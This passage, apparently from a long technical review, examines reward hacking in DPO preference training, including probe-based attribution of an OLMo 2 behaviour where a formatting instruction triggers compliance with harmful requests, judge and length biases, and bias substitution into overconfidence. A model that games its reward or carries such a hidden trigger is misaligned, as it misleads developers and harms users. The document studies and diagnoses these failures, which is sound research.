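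Results for individual prompts vary widely around the average. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a later account of the same work, includes one request that got compliant responses 95% of the time with a word limit and never without one. Safety tests that omit the word limit would miss this.

### From a changed answer to a ranking of pairs

The method compares two differences between hidden vectors. For a test prompt, the old response comes from the model before DPO and the new response from the model after it. Xiao and Aranguri feed each response, with its prompt, through the starting model and average the hidden vectors at one layer over the response's tokens. Subtracting gives the direction in which the behaviour changed:

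v_behaviour = average vector(new response) − average vector(old response)

Each preference pair gets the same treatment, again on the starting model:

v_pair = average vector(chosen) − average vector(rejected)

The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two differences. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point opposite ways. DPO pushes the policy towards chosen responses and away from rejected ones, so training on a high-scoring pair pushes the policy in roughly the direction its behaviour moved.

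In a made-up example, the vectors have two numbers, one for how far a response complies with the request and one for how much formatting it uses. The behaviour changed by (3, 1). A pair whose chosen response complies and whose rejected response refuses might have a difference of (2, 1), which scores 0.99. A pair that differs only in formatting, by (0, 2), scores 0.32. A pair whose chosen response refuses, with a difference of (−2, 0), scores −0.95. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and the scores are less extreme. In the examples that Goodfire lists from OLMo 2, they range from −0.63 to 0.59.

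The vector for a single prompt also reflects that prompt's topic and wording, so Xiao and Aranguri averaged over many prompts. Another model wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and they kept the 150 for which only the DPO model gave any harmful response, and only with a formatting instruction. They call the average of the vectors for these 150 requests the probe.

To check the probe, they added a multiple of it to the starting model's hidden vectors while that model answered. The share of harmful responses rose from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on requests without one. The probe therefore captures the conditional behaviour rather than a general willingness to comply. A version of the probe that took the new response's vectors from the DPO model raised the share to only 19%, so both differences use the starting model.

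### Finding changes that nobody specified

Using a probe requires choosing a behaviour to look for. To search without choosing one first, Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from real users and random preference pairs, and calculated the cosine for every combination of prompt and pair. This gives a matrix with prompts as rows and pairs as columns. A clustering algorithm then reorders the rows and columns to put similar ones next to each other. A block of high values marks a group of prompts whose answers all changed in the direction that a group of pairs pushes. Someone then reads examples from the block to work out what they share.

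An analysis of 350 sampled prompts and 350 sampled pairs produced blocks for bold headings, longer replies to greetings and compliance with harmful requests. Separate measurements confirmed the first two. After DPO, the model used about 6.1 bold markers per response instead of 1.1, and its replies to short greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34. Repeating the analysis on other random samples produced similar blocks.

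The paper presents the formatting trigger as a discovery of this method. In a later, more cautious account, Goodfire explains that the researchers first noticed the behaviour through a recurring prompt format in the chat collection, and does not claim that clustering alone would find it again. The relevant block mixed requests that had formatting instructions with ordinary harmful requests. Clustering could show that the model had become more compliant, but people had to identify the trigger.

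A test on OLMo 3 gives better evidence that clustering can discover bad behaviours. The clustering pointed to harmful role-play requests. When Xiao and Aranguri sampled 50 new responses to each request, the harmful share rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after. The prompts came from that cluster, so the rise on role-play requests in general may be smaller. Samples of this size would also miss most rare learned behaviours.

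### Removing the suspects and retraining

Some pairs will always rank highest, even if they didn't cause the behaviour. They might only resemble it, while the policy learned it from other pairs or from many pairs that each contributed a little. Retraining tests this directly. If the policy learned the behaviour from the top-ranked pairs, a model trained without them should show less of it, and removing the same number of random pairs should make little difference.

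Xiao and Aranguri either removed the top-ranked pairs or reversed their labels, then ran DPO again from the starting model and repeated the test. They did the same with rankings from two other methods, a gradient-based one and a language model judge. The table gives the harmful share after each run. Training on the unchanged data gave 7.63%.

| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Reverse 3,000 | Reverse 12,000 | Reverse 30,000 |
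|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut the behaviour by about 63%, and reversing their labels cut it by 78%. Removing random pairs changed little, so the drop can't come from having less data. This is good evidence that the group as a whole taught much of the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether any single pair contributed, and the 30,000 probably include many harmless ones.

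The random runs also give a rough idea of the noise. Their results after removal range from 6.67% to 8.18%, so retraining alone seems to move the figure by about a percentage point. The published error bars are at most half a point, but they reflect only the choice of test prompts. A fall from 7.63% to 2.86% is far larger than the variation between the random runs, but many of the gaps between the three ranking methods are not.

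Reversing 30,000 random labels also lowered the harmful share, to 4.96%, perhaps because contradictory labels keep the policy closer to its starting point. Compared with that run, reversing the labels the probe selected cut the behaviour by about 67%, rather than 78%.

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs left general ability intact. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems was 72.9% after removal, compared with 72.5% on the full data. Reversing the pairs' labels instead lowered accuracy to 68.2%, but reversing random labels lowered it almost as much, to 68.5%. The loss therefore probably comes from reversing labels that were correct. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.8% to 9.2% after removal, a difference close to the margin of error.

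### Gradients, a judge and the cost of ranking

Gradient-based attribution estimates how a training step on one pair would change the loss on examples of the target behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri adapted the LESS method to DPO. They trained a small add-on to the model on 5% of the data, then calculated the gradient of the DPO loss for every pair. They also calculated it for 150 target pairs, in which a harmful response was marked as chosen and a harmless one as rejected. A preference pair ranks highly if its gradient points the same way as those of the target pairs.

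The simpler method used GPT-5-mini as a judge to rate how toxic each response was, and ranked pairs highest when the chosen response was much more toxic than the rejected one. Also having the judge rate how well each response followed instructions did not improve the results.

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, which Goodfire acknowledges by calling the method cheaper "once the probe is trained". Building it meant sampling 100 responses from each of two models to 8,000 requests, each with and without a formatting instruction, and having GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million responses. The judge's ranking needed only about 757,000 scores, so a developer tracing this one behaviour might have paid less with the judge. The probe becomes cheaper with use because the vectors for the pairs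 don't depend on the behaviour and can be reused in later searches. It could presumably also be built from far fewer requests, though the study did not try this.

Removing pairs worked slightly better with the probe, whose best result was 2.86%, than with gradients (3.10%) or the judge (3.48%), but these gaps are within the noise. The judge reached its best result after removing 3,000 pairs, a tenth as many as the probe needed. For a developer who wants to delete as few pairs as possible, the judge and the gradients did better here.

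When pairs were ranked by gradients, removing 30,000 worked less well than removing 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure a local effect and become unreliable for pairs that are less like the target, whereas similarity between hidden vectors stays reliable further down the ranking. They did not test this explanation, and one noisy run could account for some of the difference.

The judge also had an advantage it would often lack, because the behaviour involved harm, which a language model can rate from the text alone. A probe needs only examples of answers that changed, so it could still work for a behaviour that is hard to describe in a prompt to a judge.

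Attribution can also suggest which generator models are responsible for the behaviour. For each of the 20 models, Xiao and Aranguri calculated the share of its chosen responses that were among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They removed every pair involving the four models with the highest shares. The best version cut the behaviour by 85%, to 1.17%, without lowering the mathematics score. It used a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately and keeps the highest score.

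This was a much larger change to the data, since the four models had written the chosen response in 92,622 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset. No control run removed four other models, and each ranking method picked a different set of four. The result shows that dropping some generators can work, but it is weak evidence that these four contributed more to the bad behaviour than the others did.

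### Wrong labels or a shortcut?

In all five top-ranked pairs that Goodfire summarises, the prompt asked for crude, sexual or mocking writing, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri conclude that such pairs are mislabelled. If so, the policy learned the preference that GPT-4o had recorded, which is the wrong-label fault described at the start, and did not exploit anything. General ability also rose during DPO, with the mathematics score rising from 53.8% to 72.5%, so this would not count as reward hacking under Curci and colleagues' benchmark definition.

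Whether a label is wrong depends on what the developer wants. One of the five prompts asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and many readers would see no harm in writing it. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refused to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. There is a better case for calling that label an error, because it favours the refusal.

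Wrong labels also don't fully explain the trigger. They would teach a policy to comply with harmful requests, but not to comply mainly when there is a word limit. The top-ranked prompts often contained detailed instructions about tone and format. A refusal cannot follow those instructions, so GPT-4o may have preferred compliance more often when they were present. The policy could then have learned a shortcut based on the prompt rather than the response, treating a formatting instruction as a sign that compliance was preferred. Researchers could test this by deleting the formatting instructions from the top-ranked prompts, keeping the labels and retraining. If the model then complied about equally often with and without a formatting instruction, the trigger probably came from those prompts.

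The right fix depends on whether the labels are wrong or the policy has learned a shortcut. If the labels are wrong, removing the pairs stops them from teaching the bad behaviour, and correcting them also teaches the right preference. If the policy has learned a shortcut, most of the labels are right. In many of the pairs that taught OLMo 2 to use bold headings, for example, the chosen response may also have been the better answer. Removing those pairs would lose what they teach about quality, and reversing them would teach the policy to prefer worse answers. Reading a sample of the top-ranked pairs without seeing the labels would help a developer tell which case applies.

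The retraining results only partly support the wrong-label account. If the labels were wrong, reversing a pair should help at least as much as removing it. That was true for the probe's top 30,000 pairs but not for smaller groups. Removing the top 12,000 cut the harmful share to 3.30%, whereas reversing them left it at 6.33%, higher than after reversing 12,000 random labels. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the policy needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise. This doesn't explain why reversing mislabelled pairs would work less well than removing them. Repeated runs would show whether the difference is real.

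### Tracing a known regression in Olmo 3

The next generation of the model had a similar fault, the drop in refusals that Bhalla and colleagues measured after DPO. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) published an account of their investigation in September. Standard refusal tests could already detect the drop, so the open question was which data had caused it.

Ai2 writes that the researchers traced "part of the regression" to pairs that preferred compliance over refusal, and the retraining experiments support the qualifier "part of". Across four models, removing data did not consistently increase refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Adding a refusal-favouring term to the training objective came closer to achieving this.

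The success of that extra term is weak evidence of where the problem came from. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, removing pairs can only stop the policy from learning something, whereas a large enough term can push refusals beyond anything in the data. The term could therefore restore refusals even if the researchers had blamed the wrong pairs. The removal runs are a better test of attribution, and their mixed results suggest that the flagged pairs were only one of the causes.

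Some causes may lie outside the preference data. If fine-tuning first taught the model its odd fan fiction, as Bhalla and colleagues suggest, ranking the preference pairs would still have produced a list of suspect pairs, but none of them would have been the original source.

### What attribution needs, and what it can miss

Both investigations depended on Ai2 releasing the preference pairs, the training recipe and the model from just before DPO. The probe method requires that earlier model to calculate its vectors, and retraining has to start from it. Xiao and Aranguri say that the OLMo family was the only recent, competitive open-source family to provide all of this. Outside researchers need a developer to release these materials, but a company that trains its own models already has them and could run the same tests privately.

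Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since each cell in the table above required a full DPO run. For that reason, Xiao and Aranguri used it to test only one behaviour thoroughly, compliance with harmful requests. They confirmed the bold headings, the longer greetings and the role-play problem by measuring the models before and after DPO, but did not retrain to find out whether the matching pairs caused them. It is therefore unknown whether the method works as well for a diffuse habit, such as a preference for long answers.

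The method assumes that a behaviour corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of hidden vectors. The steering test supports this for the formatting trigger. If a behaviour takes several unrelated forms, the averaged probe might match none of them well. Averaging over all the tokens in a response could also hide a change to one sentence of a long answer.

Likelihood displacement violates a more basic assumption, that training moves the policy from the rejected response towards the chosen one. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, training on pairs in which both responses were refusals made the models refuse less, yet a probe for lost refusals would probably score those pairs near zero. Gradient-based attribution might do better, because it estimates how a training step changes the probabilities of other responses. No published work has yet tested either method on such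 a case.

In OLMo 2's data, the preferred response was a refusal in some pairs and compliance in others. The clustering linked both groups to the same harmful prompts, with opposite signs. A high score can identify the pairs in each group, but it doesn't explain why the model followed the ones that favoured compliance.

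## Which tests of the trained model tell hacking from improvement?

Attribution requires a bad behaviour that someone has already noticed. More often, a developer has a finished model and a training log that shows no problems, and wants to know whether the model improved. The quickest check is to have the judge that labelled the preference pairs score the new model's answers, but a good score is very weak evidence of improvement because DPO trained the model to satisfy that judge.

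Suppose the judge gives an extra half point to any answer with a bulleted list. Before DPO, the answers deserve 6.0 out of 10 on average and 20% of them have lists, so the judge's average score is 6.1. After DPO, the average they deserve falls to 5.9, but 90% of them have lists, so the judge's average score rises to 6.35.

A bad result from the same judge is more useful than a good one, because the judge's biases can hardly explain it. The late decline that Nguyen and colleagues saw in their summaries is an example.

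### Other judges, length control and people

A judge from another model family should not share the labelling judge's bias towards related models. Yao and colleagues' model did well on labels from Qwen3 evaluators but less well when GPT-4o scored it. Still, judges from different companies often have similar preferences. If a second judge adds 0.3 points for a list where the labelling judge adds 0.5, its average in the example rises from 6.06 to 6.17, and both judges' scores show an improvement that did not happen.

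Length control corrects for one shared bias, the preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a regression on the judge's verdicts to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. If a model wins 60% of comparisons (log-odds of 0.41) and the regression estimates that length added 0.5 to the log-odds, the adjusted log-odds are −0.09 and the adjusted win rate is 48%.

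The adjustment can reverse a ranking. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent. In the table, GPO is an iterative method that uses a learned preference model, and GPRL is their own online reinforcement learning method.

| Method | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
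|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,837 | 37.9% | 40.3% |
| GPO, 2-billion-parameter preference model | 2,582 | 48.3% | 37.7% |
| GPRL, 8-billion-parameter preference model | 1,600 | 48.3% | 56.5% |

GPO's raw win rate is ten points higher than DPO's and level with GPRL's. After length control, it is slightly below DPO's and 19 points below GPRL's. The length-control regression adjusts only for length, so a judge's preference for headings or a confident tone still has its full effect on the score. The regression also doesn't distinguish padding from useful explanation, so it may lower the score of a model whose longer answers really are better.

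Human raters don't belong to the judge's model family, and they can be the people who will use the model. They sometimes notice differences that a fixed test misses. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which extra training changed a reward model's accuracy on a preference test by at most one point. Yet people rated the policy trained with that reward model as more useful (57.8% against 50.9%). This result comes from a single run.

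But people also like long answers and lists, and they disagree with one another. In another study described there, three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate identical responses on mental health, and their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Interviews showed that they disagreed because their clinical frameworks were incompatible, not because they were careless. An average rating would hide this disagreement. It is probably better to ask raters narrow questions, such as whether a stated fact is right, as well as which answer they prefer.

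### What a flat benchmark score rules out

Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, can be scored without relying on a judge's preferences. A flat score on such tasks does not rule out reward hacking, although researchers often treat it as a sign that none has occurred. Curci and colleagues define reward hacking as a flat score alongside a rising margin. A flat mathematics score means that training failed if the pairs were meant to teach mathematics, and otherwise means only that mathematics did not get worse.

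An unchanged test score is evidence that DPO did not harm the tested ability, but it shows little about other abilities, because the DPO loss barely constrains text that appears in no preference pair. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy can still minimise the loss after shrinking the probability of every response in the data by the same factor and giving the freed probability to any other text.

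Kim and colleagues also trained a model for one step on a single pair. The chosen response and a response with a similar meaning became more likely, while other responses hardly changed. Real training uses many pairs, whose effects interact, but the result suggests that some benchmark scores may stay stable simply because the benchmark's answers are too different from the preference pairs for training to affect them much. A policy could therefore keep its mathematics score and still fill its chat answers with invented links.

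Sample size also limits the conclusion. On 1,000 questions with 61% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a real loss of two points could easily go unnoticed. An average score that stays flat can also hide large differences in safety, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### Prompts that set the shortcut against the task

A more direct test uses cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, does this by varying length and formatting. In its easy comparisons, the better response also has the more attractive style. In the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the worse response has the more attractive style.

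In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained explicit reward models on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset and tested them this way. With ordinary training, their 4-billion-parameter model was right on 91.3% of easy comparisons, 74.4% of normal ones and 41.3% of hard ones. Guessing would get 50% of the hard ones right, so style often outweighed quality. The overall score of 69.0% does not show this. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 49.8% on the hard comparisons, still no better than chance.

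The same test can be applied to a DPO-trained model's implicit reward, but testing the model's writing requires prompts instead of pairs. If the suspected shortcut is lists, half of the prompts could ask for something that suits a list, such as packing instructions, and the other half for a one-sentence explanation. Suppose the model handles 70% of both kinds well before DPO, and afterwards 80% of the list prompts but only 50% of the others. A real improvement should not cause a 20-point drop on prompts that don't suit a list. In an ordinary test set, where perhaps 10% of prompts call for something other than a list, the average would rise from 70% to 77%, which would look like an improvement.

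The prompts that oppose the shortcut may be harder, so the comparison with the model before DPO matters. The test also works only if someone suspects the right shortcut.

### Editing one feature at a time

Two responses usually differ in several ways at once, so a counterfactual test edits one feature of a response, keeps the rest as close to the original as possible, and checks whether the implicit reward changes.

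In one version of the ice example, the density answer is a bulleted list, the bubble answer is a plain paragraph and the margin is 2.0. To test the effect of the bullets, we can rewrite the density answer as a paragraph with the same facts and recompute its implicit reward. If the reward drops from 0.5 to −1.2, the margin falls to 0.3. The policy still ranks the right answer first, but the bullets accounted for 1.7 of the original margin.

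Liu and colleagues use two measures of this kind for explicit reward models. They edit the chosen response with fixed rules that neutralise formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases, and leave the rejected response unchanged. They then measure the absolute change in the margin and check whether the edited response now scores below the rejected one, which they call a preference flip. Their formula also counts a flip when the model ranked the pair in the wrong order before the edit, so a tester who wants only true reversals can start from pairs with a positive margin. Keeping the sign of the change also helps, because the absolute value doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the score.

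They found that several kinds of surface edit changed the margin substantially. When they measured each pair's sensitivity before training and gave sensitive pairs less weight, accuracy on the hard comparisons was 38.5%, compared with 41.3% for ordinary training. When they kept updating the measurements during training, accuracy rose to 50.0%. Sensitivity to a shortcut therefore depends on the current model as well as the pair, so a developer should repeat the test on the final checkpoint.

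An audit by Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy, summarised in *Reward Bias Substitution*, illustrates what such tests can uncover. They rewrote responses without changing their length and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used explicit reward model. Of 17 candidate features, 10 raised the score even though a frontier language model judged them to be worse. These included triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. The researchers caution that a policy does not necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

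The closest results for DPO itself come from Zhang and colleagues' tests of Zephyr. Adding exclamation marks to a response usually raised the model's implicit reward, but adding emojis did not.

The implicit reward depends heavily on exact wording, so a rewrite might change it even without touching the feature being tested. To control for this, a tester can paraphrase about as much of the density answer while keeping the bullets. If that edit also lowers the reward by 1.5, the bullets explain little of the 1.7. Counting bullets in the model's own answers also helps, since a preference between two texts matters little if the policy would never write either.

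### When a removed bias moves to another feature

A developer who finds that a model overrates length will probably add a length penalty and test for length again. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and colleagues argue that the model can pass this second test while the bias moves to another feature, such as a confident tone. Features that a reward model wrongly favours tend to be correlated, so an optimiser that can no longer increase its reward through one may do so through another.

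The tests compare the policy trained with the original reward to the policy trained with the corrected one. The outcome depends on how true quality changed and whether any other spurious feature changed.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
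| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The paper's main theorem is that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true quality of every response in the set.

The proof is an example with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The learned reward is length + confidence + quality, and the correction removes length. The three features are uncorrelated on the fixed set. Only the reference model varies. Its responses follow a normal distribution in which length may be correlated with confidence and quality.

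As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β). If the features follow a normal distribution and the reward is a sum of features, this shifts their averages but doesn't change their correlations. Rewarding length therefore also raises the average of any feature that tends to accompany length in the reference model's answers. Removing the length reward changes average confidence by −(correlation of length and confidence)/β and average quality by −(correlation of length and quality)/β. With β = 1, four reference models give four outcomes.

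| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the reference model's longer answers tend to be better, so the length reward had been raising quality by accident, and removing it loses that gain. Every benchmark score computed from the fixed set is the same in all four cases, because the set's responses, their features, both versions of the reward and the true quality do not change.

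The labels are a little odd because any change in another spurious feature counts as substitution, even the fall in confidence in the two middle rows, which many developers would welcome. Confidence would rise instead if shorter answers tended to sound more confident.

A ranking test also can't detect a change in the scale of the reward, even when the reference model stays the same. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings and the accuracy on pairs unchanged, but the policy moves as if β had been halved. A correction usually changes the reward's scale as well as its direction.

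Fixed scores are still useful, despite the theorem about what they cannot guarantee. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with how well the resulting policies performed. That correlation is high enough to discard poor candidates, but not to confirm that a correction worked. The proof also has an exception when the fixed responses are samples from the reference model and β is known, because a tester can then reweight them to estimate what the new policy will write. The estimate becomes unreliable when the new policy favours responses that the reference model rarely produces.

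A second theorem shows that measuring true quality and every listed spurious feature on both policies' own outputs is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions in the table. Its practical value is as a guide to what developers should measure, but they still need a trustworthy measure of quality.

### A length penalty that led to overconfidence

To show substitution in a real model, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, and the Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens, at strengths of 0, 4 and 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the models on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and TriviaQA, which requires a written answer. For TriviaQA, the model's output also included an estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

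| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at the highest penalty the model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points, while its confidence rose slightly. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were correct. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems. Reinforcement learning without the penalty caused none of them.

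This is probably because reward models favour confident answers and a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words. The experiment didn't test that mechanism directly. The main evidence for calling this substitution instead of overcorrection is a rise of only four points in average confidence. The drop in accuracy is much larger, though uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29–52% for the strongest penalty. The study used one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the same language model graded all the TriviaQA answers.

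Sycophancy, the tendency to give in to or flatter the user, showed no clear change. A length penalty could still favour agreement with the user in some other settings. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

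Another experiment shows how a model can pass a fixed test almost automatically. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published calibration method, which subtracts the part of the reward that length predicts, to five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval responses, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model has to choose between answers to the same prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, calibration lowered the length-controlled win rate for two models, raised it for two and made no clear difference for the fifth. All the differences were under two points.

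### Thirty published corrections

The same paper surveys 30 works on reducing such biases. None reports enough evidence to certify a successful correction, though many of the corrections may have worked. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the new experiments rather than the original papers. Twelve others tested the policy's outputs and found an improvement, but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen gave too little evidence to classify. No work in the survey measured how confident the policy's answers sounded.

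One of the five is the DPO length penalty of Park and colleagues. Their large gains in win rate came from comparing runs with different values of β. At β = 0.05 on the summarisation task, adding the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. They called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each figure comes from a single run, so neither judgement accounts for variation between runs.

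### How much carries over to DPO

An appendix extends the theory to DPO by treating the implicit reward as the learned reward. This works because a DPO-trained policy is always the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. The impossibility theorem then applies to corrections that edit the implicit reward after training, provided that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the benchmark result. Tests that compare two responses to the same prompt meet this condition.

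Most corrections for DPO instead change the loss or the data and retrain the model. The proof does not cover these, because there is no single edit to hold fixed while the reference model varies. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion to hold but do not prove it. The positive result also applies to these corrections, since comparing two policies' outputs requires no knowledge of how either was trained. A developer could train one DPO model with a length penalty and one without, sample both on the same prompts, and compare length, confidence, sycophancy and an independent measure of quality. The paper also recommends repeating the comparison starting from at least two unrelated reference models.

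### What such a comparison would still miss

The theory assumes that each feature measures something distinct and can vary while the others stay fixed, which is only roughly true of text. For example, a ten-word answer has little room for bullets, so length and bullets can't vary independently. The theory also requires bounded rewards, which for DPO means that the policy must not have made any of the reference model's responses almost infinitely more or less likely. A policy that has collapsed onto a few answers breaks this condition, and methods without a reference model don't guarantee that it holds.

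The test can't detect changes in features missing from the list, so it can show at most that no substitution occurred among the measured features. Adding features helps, but it also creates more false alarms. With 20 unrelated features and a 5% significance level, on average one will appear to have changed by chance. The test can also miss substitution in features that partly reflect quality. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so the theory may class length as relevant. A shift towards longer answers then doesn't count as substitution, even if much of the extra text is padding.

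Averages can also hide a change. If every answer was 200 tokens before training, and afterwards half are 100 and half are 300, the average is still 200. Comparing whole distributions and separating results by prompt type would reveal this. Rare triggers are harder to catch. OLMo 2 tended to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, but this would hardly affect any average over ordinary chat prompts, however many features the developer measured.

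## Does changing the loss or the data prevent it?

Every proposed remedy for reward hacking in DPO is based on an assumed cause, so trying the remedy also tests that assumption. If a policy fails because it learned the generators' habits, removing those habits from the data should improve its answers. A smaller margin or a steadier loss curve is weak evidence that a remedy worked, because many remedies change those numbers directly, whether or not the policy's answers improve.

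### Changes to the DPO loss

Let h be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For the ice pair, log-ratios of 5 and −15 give h = 20. DPO's loss is −log σ(βh), which keeps falling as h grows. IPO uses a squared error instead:

(h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the IPO loss is lowest when the gap h is 5, so training reduces any larger gap. This finite target also weakens the effect of slight preferences on the policy. If the longer response wins 60% of pairs and nothing else predicts the label, the best gap is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. A policy that started with an even split would then write the longer response 73% of the time, compared with 98% under DPO at the same β. But IPO limits only the size of the gap, and the policy can reach the target as easily by adding bullet points as by improving the physics.

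Conservative DPO (cDPO) also gives a finite margin by assuming that every label has a fixed chance of being wrong. If that chance is 10%, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

Another change adds a likelihood term, −log π(y_c|x), to the DPO loss to discourage the policy from lowering the chosen response's probability. Chosen and rejected log-ratios of 5 and −15 give the same DPO loss as −20 and −40, but the added term is 25 higher in the second case. The term might also restrain exaggeration, since fine-tuning on responses with three bold headings moved Geng and colleagues' model towards three, whereas DPO pushed it to 81. However, the term also trains the policy to imitate everything in the chosen responses, including another generator's habits.

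χPO replaces each log-ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which penalises large increases in probability much more strongly. Suppose that β is 0.1 and only the chosen response's probability changes. To reach a margin of 2, DPO must make that response 485 million times as likely, and χPO only about 18 times. The restraint works in one direction, though. If only the rejected response changes, χPO still has to make it about 180 million times less likely.

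SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, drops the reference model and requires a minimum margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Under DPO, a gain of 0.02 per token adds 6 to the log-ratio of a 300-token response but only 2 to that of a 100-token one. Dividing by length removes this advantage but doesn't change the labels, so if the chosen response is usually longer, the policy can still learn whatever style goes with length.

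*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* keeps DPO's loss but adjusts β for each pair. It lowers β when it estimates that a slightly lower value would separate the two responses more clearly. The method beat most other losses on chat benchmarks. However, a shortcut can also separate responses clearly, so the method might make shortcuts easier to learn, and those benchmarks might not reveal this.

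### Two types of hacking caused by rare responses

Of these losses, cDPO allows for labels that are wrong by chance, but it treats every label as equally doubtful. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, argue that chance errors do the most damage to responses that the data rarely cover. Many other comparisons can outweigh a wrong label on a common response, but a rare response may have no other comparisons to correct the error. In what they call Type I reward hacking, a rare, poor response is preferred by chance and the policy learns to write it. In Type II, a rare, good response is rejected by chance, and a policy that already wrote it stops doing so.

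They prove that both can happen with only three possible responses. Suppose the density answer has a true reward of 1, the bubble answer and a refusal each have 0, and the reference model writes each response a third of the time. The policy gives each response a score between 0 and 1 and writes it with probability proportional to exp(score). Many pairs compare the density answer with the bubble answer, but only one compares the density answer with the refusal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the refusal has a 27% chance of winning that comparison.

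If the refusal wins, DPO with β = 0.1 raises its score to the maximum, because no other pair lowers it. The density answer's score also reaches the maximum, so the policy writes each of the two 42% of the time, whereas the best policy would write the density answer 58% of the time. This one unlucky label reduces expected reward by about 0.15.

Staying close to the reference model doesn't prevent this. In the example, the damaged policy has a KL divergence of 0.08 from the reference model and the best policy has 0.12, so a KL penalty would penalise the damaged policy less. The penalty measures distance from the reference model, not how much evidence the data contain about each response. In the general proposition, DPO, IPO and SimPO can lose more than 0.15 with at least 10% probability, for any β, even when the data cover the best response well. The same holds for χPO when β is at most 1/3.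 For Type II, the proof starts from a reference model that is already the best policy. All four methods, and DPO with a likelihood term, can then lose more than 0.1, though for IPO and χPO the proof covers only parameter values up to 1.

These results qualify the idea that random labelling errors mostly dilute the training signal. They don't explain shortcuts, however, because more comparisons would correct random errors but not consistent patterns in the generator's output. Labels that follow a fixed rule, such as preferring the larger model's response, have no random error.

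### POWER and its dynamic labels

Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy for Type I is called POWER. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels. In place of the KL penalty, it rewards variety through a weighted entropy, in which longer responses count for less. If a(y) is a response's average log-probability per token, the practical loss is

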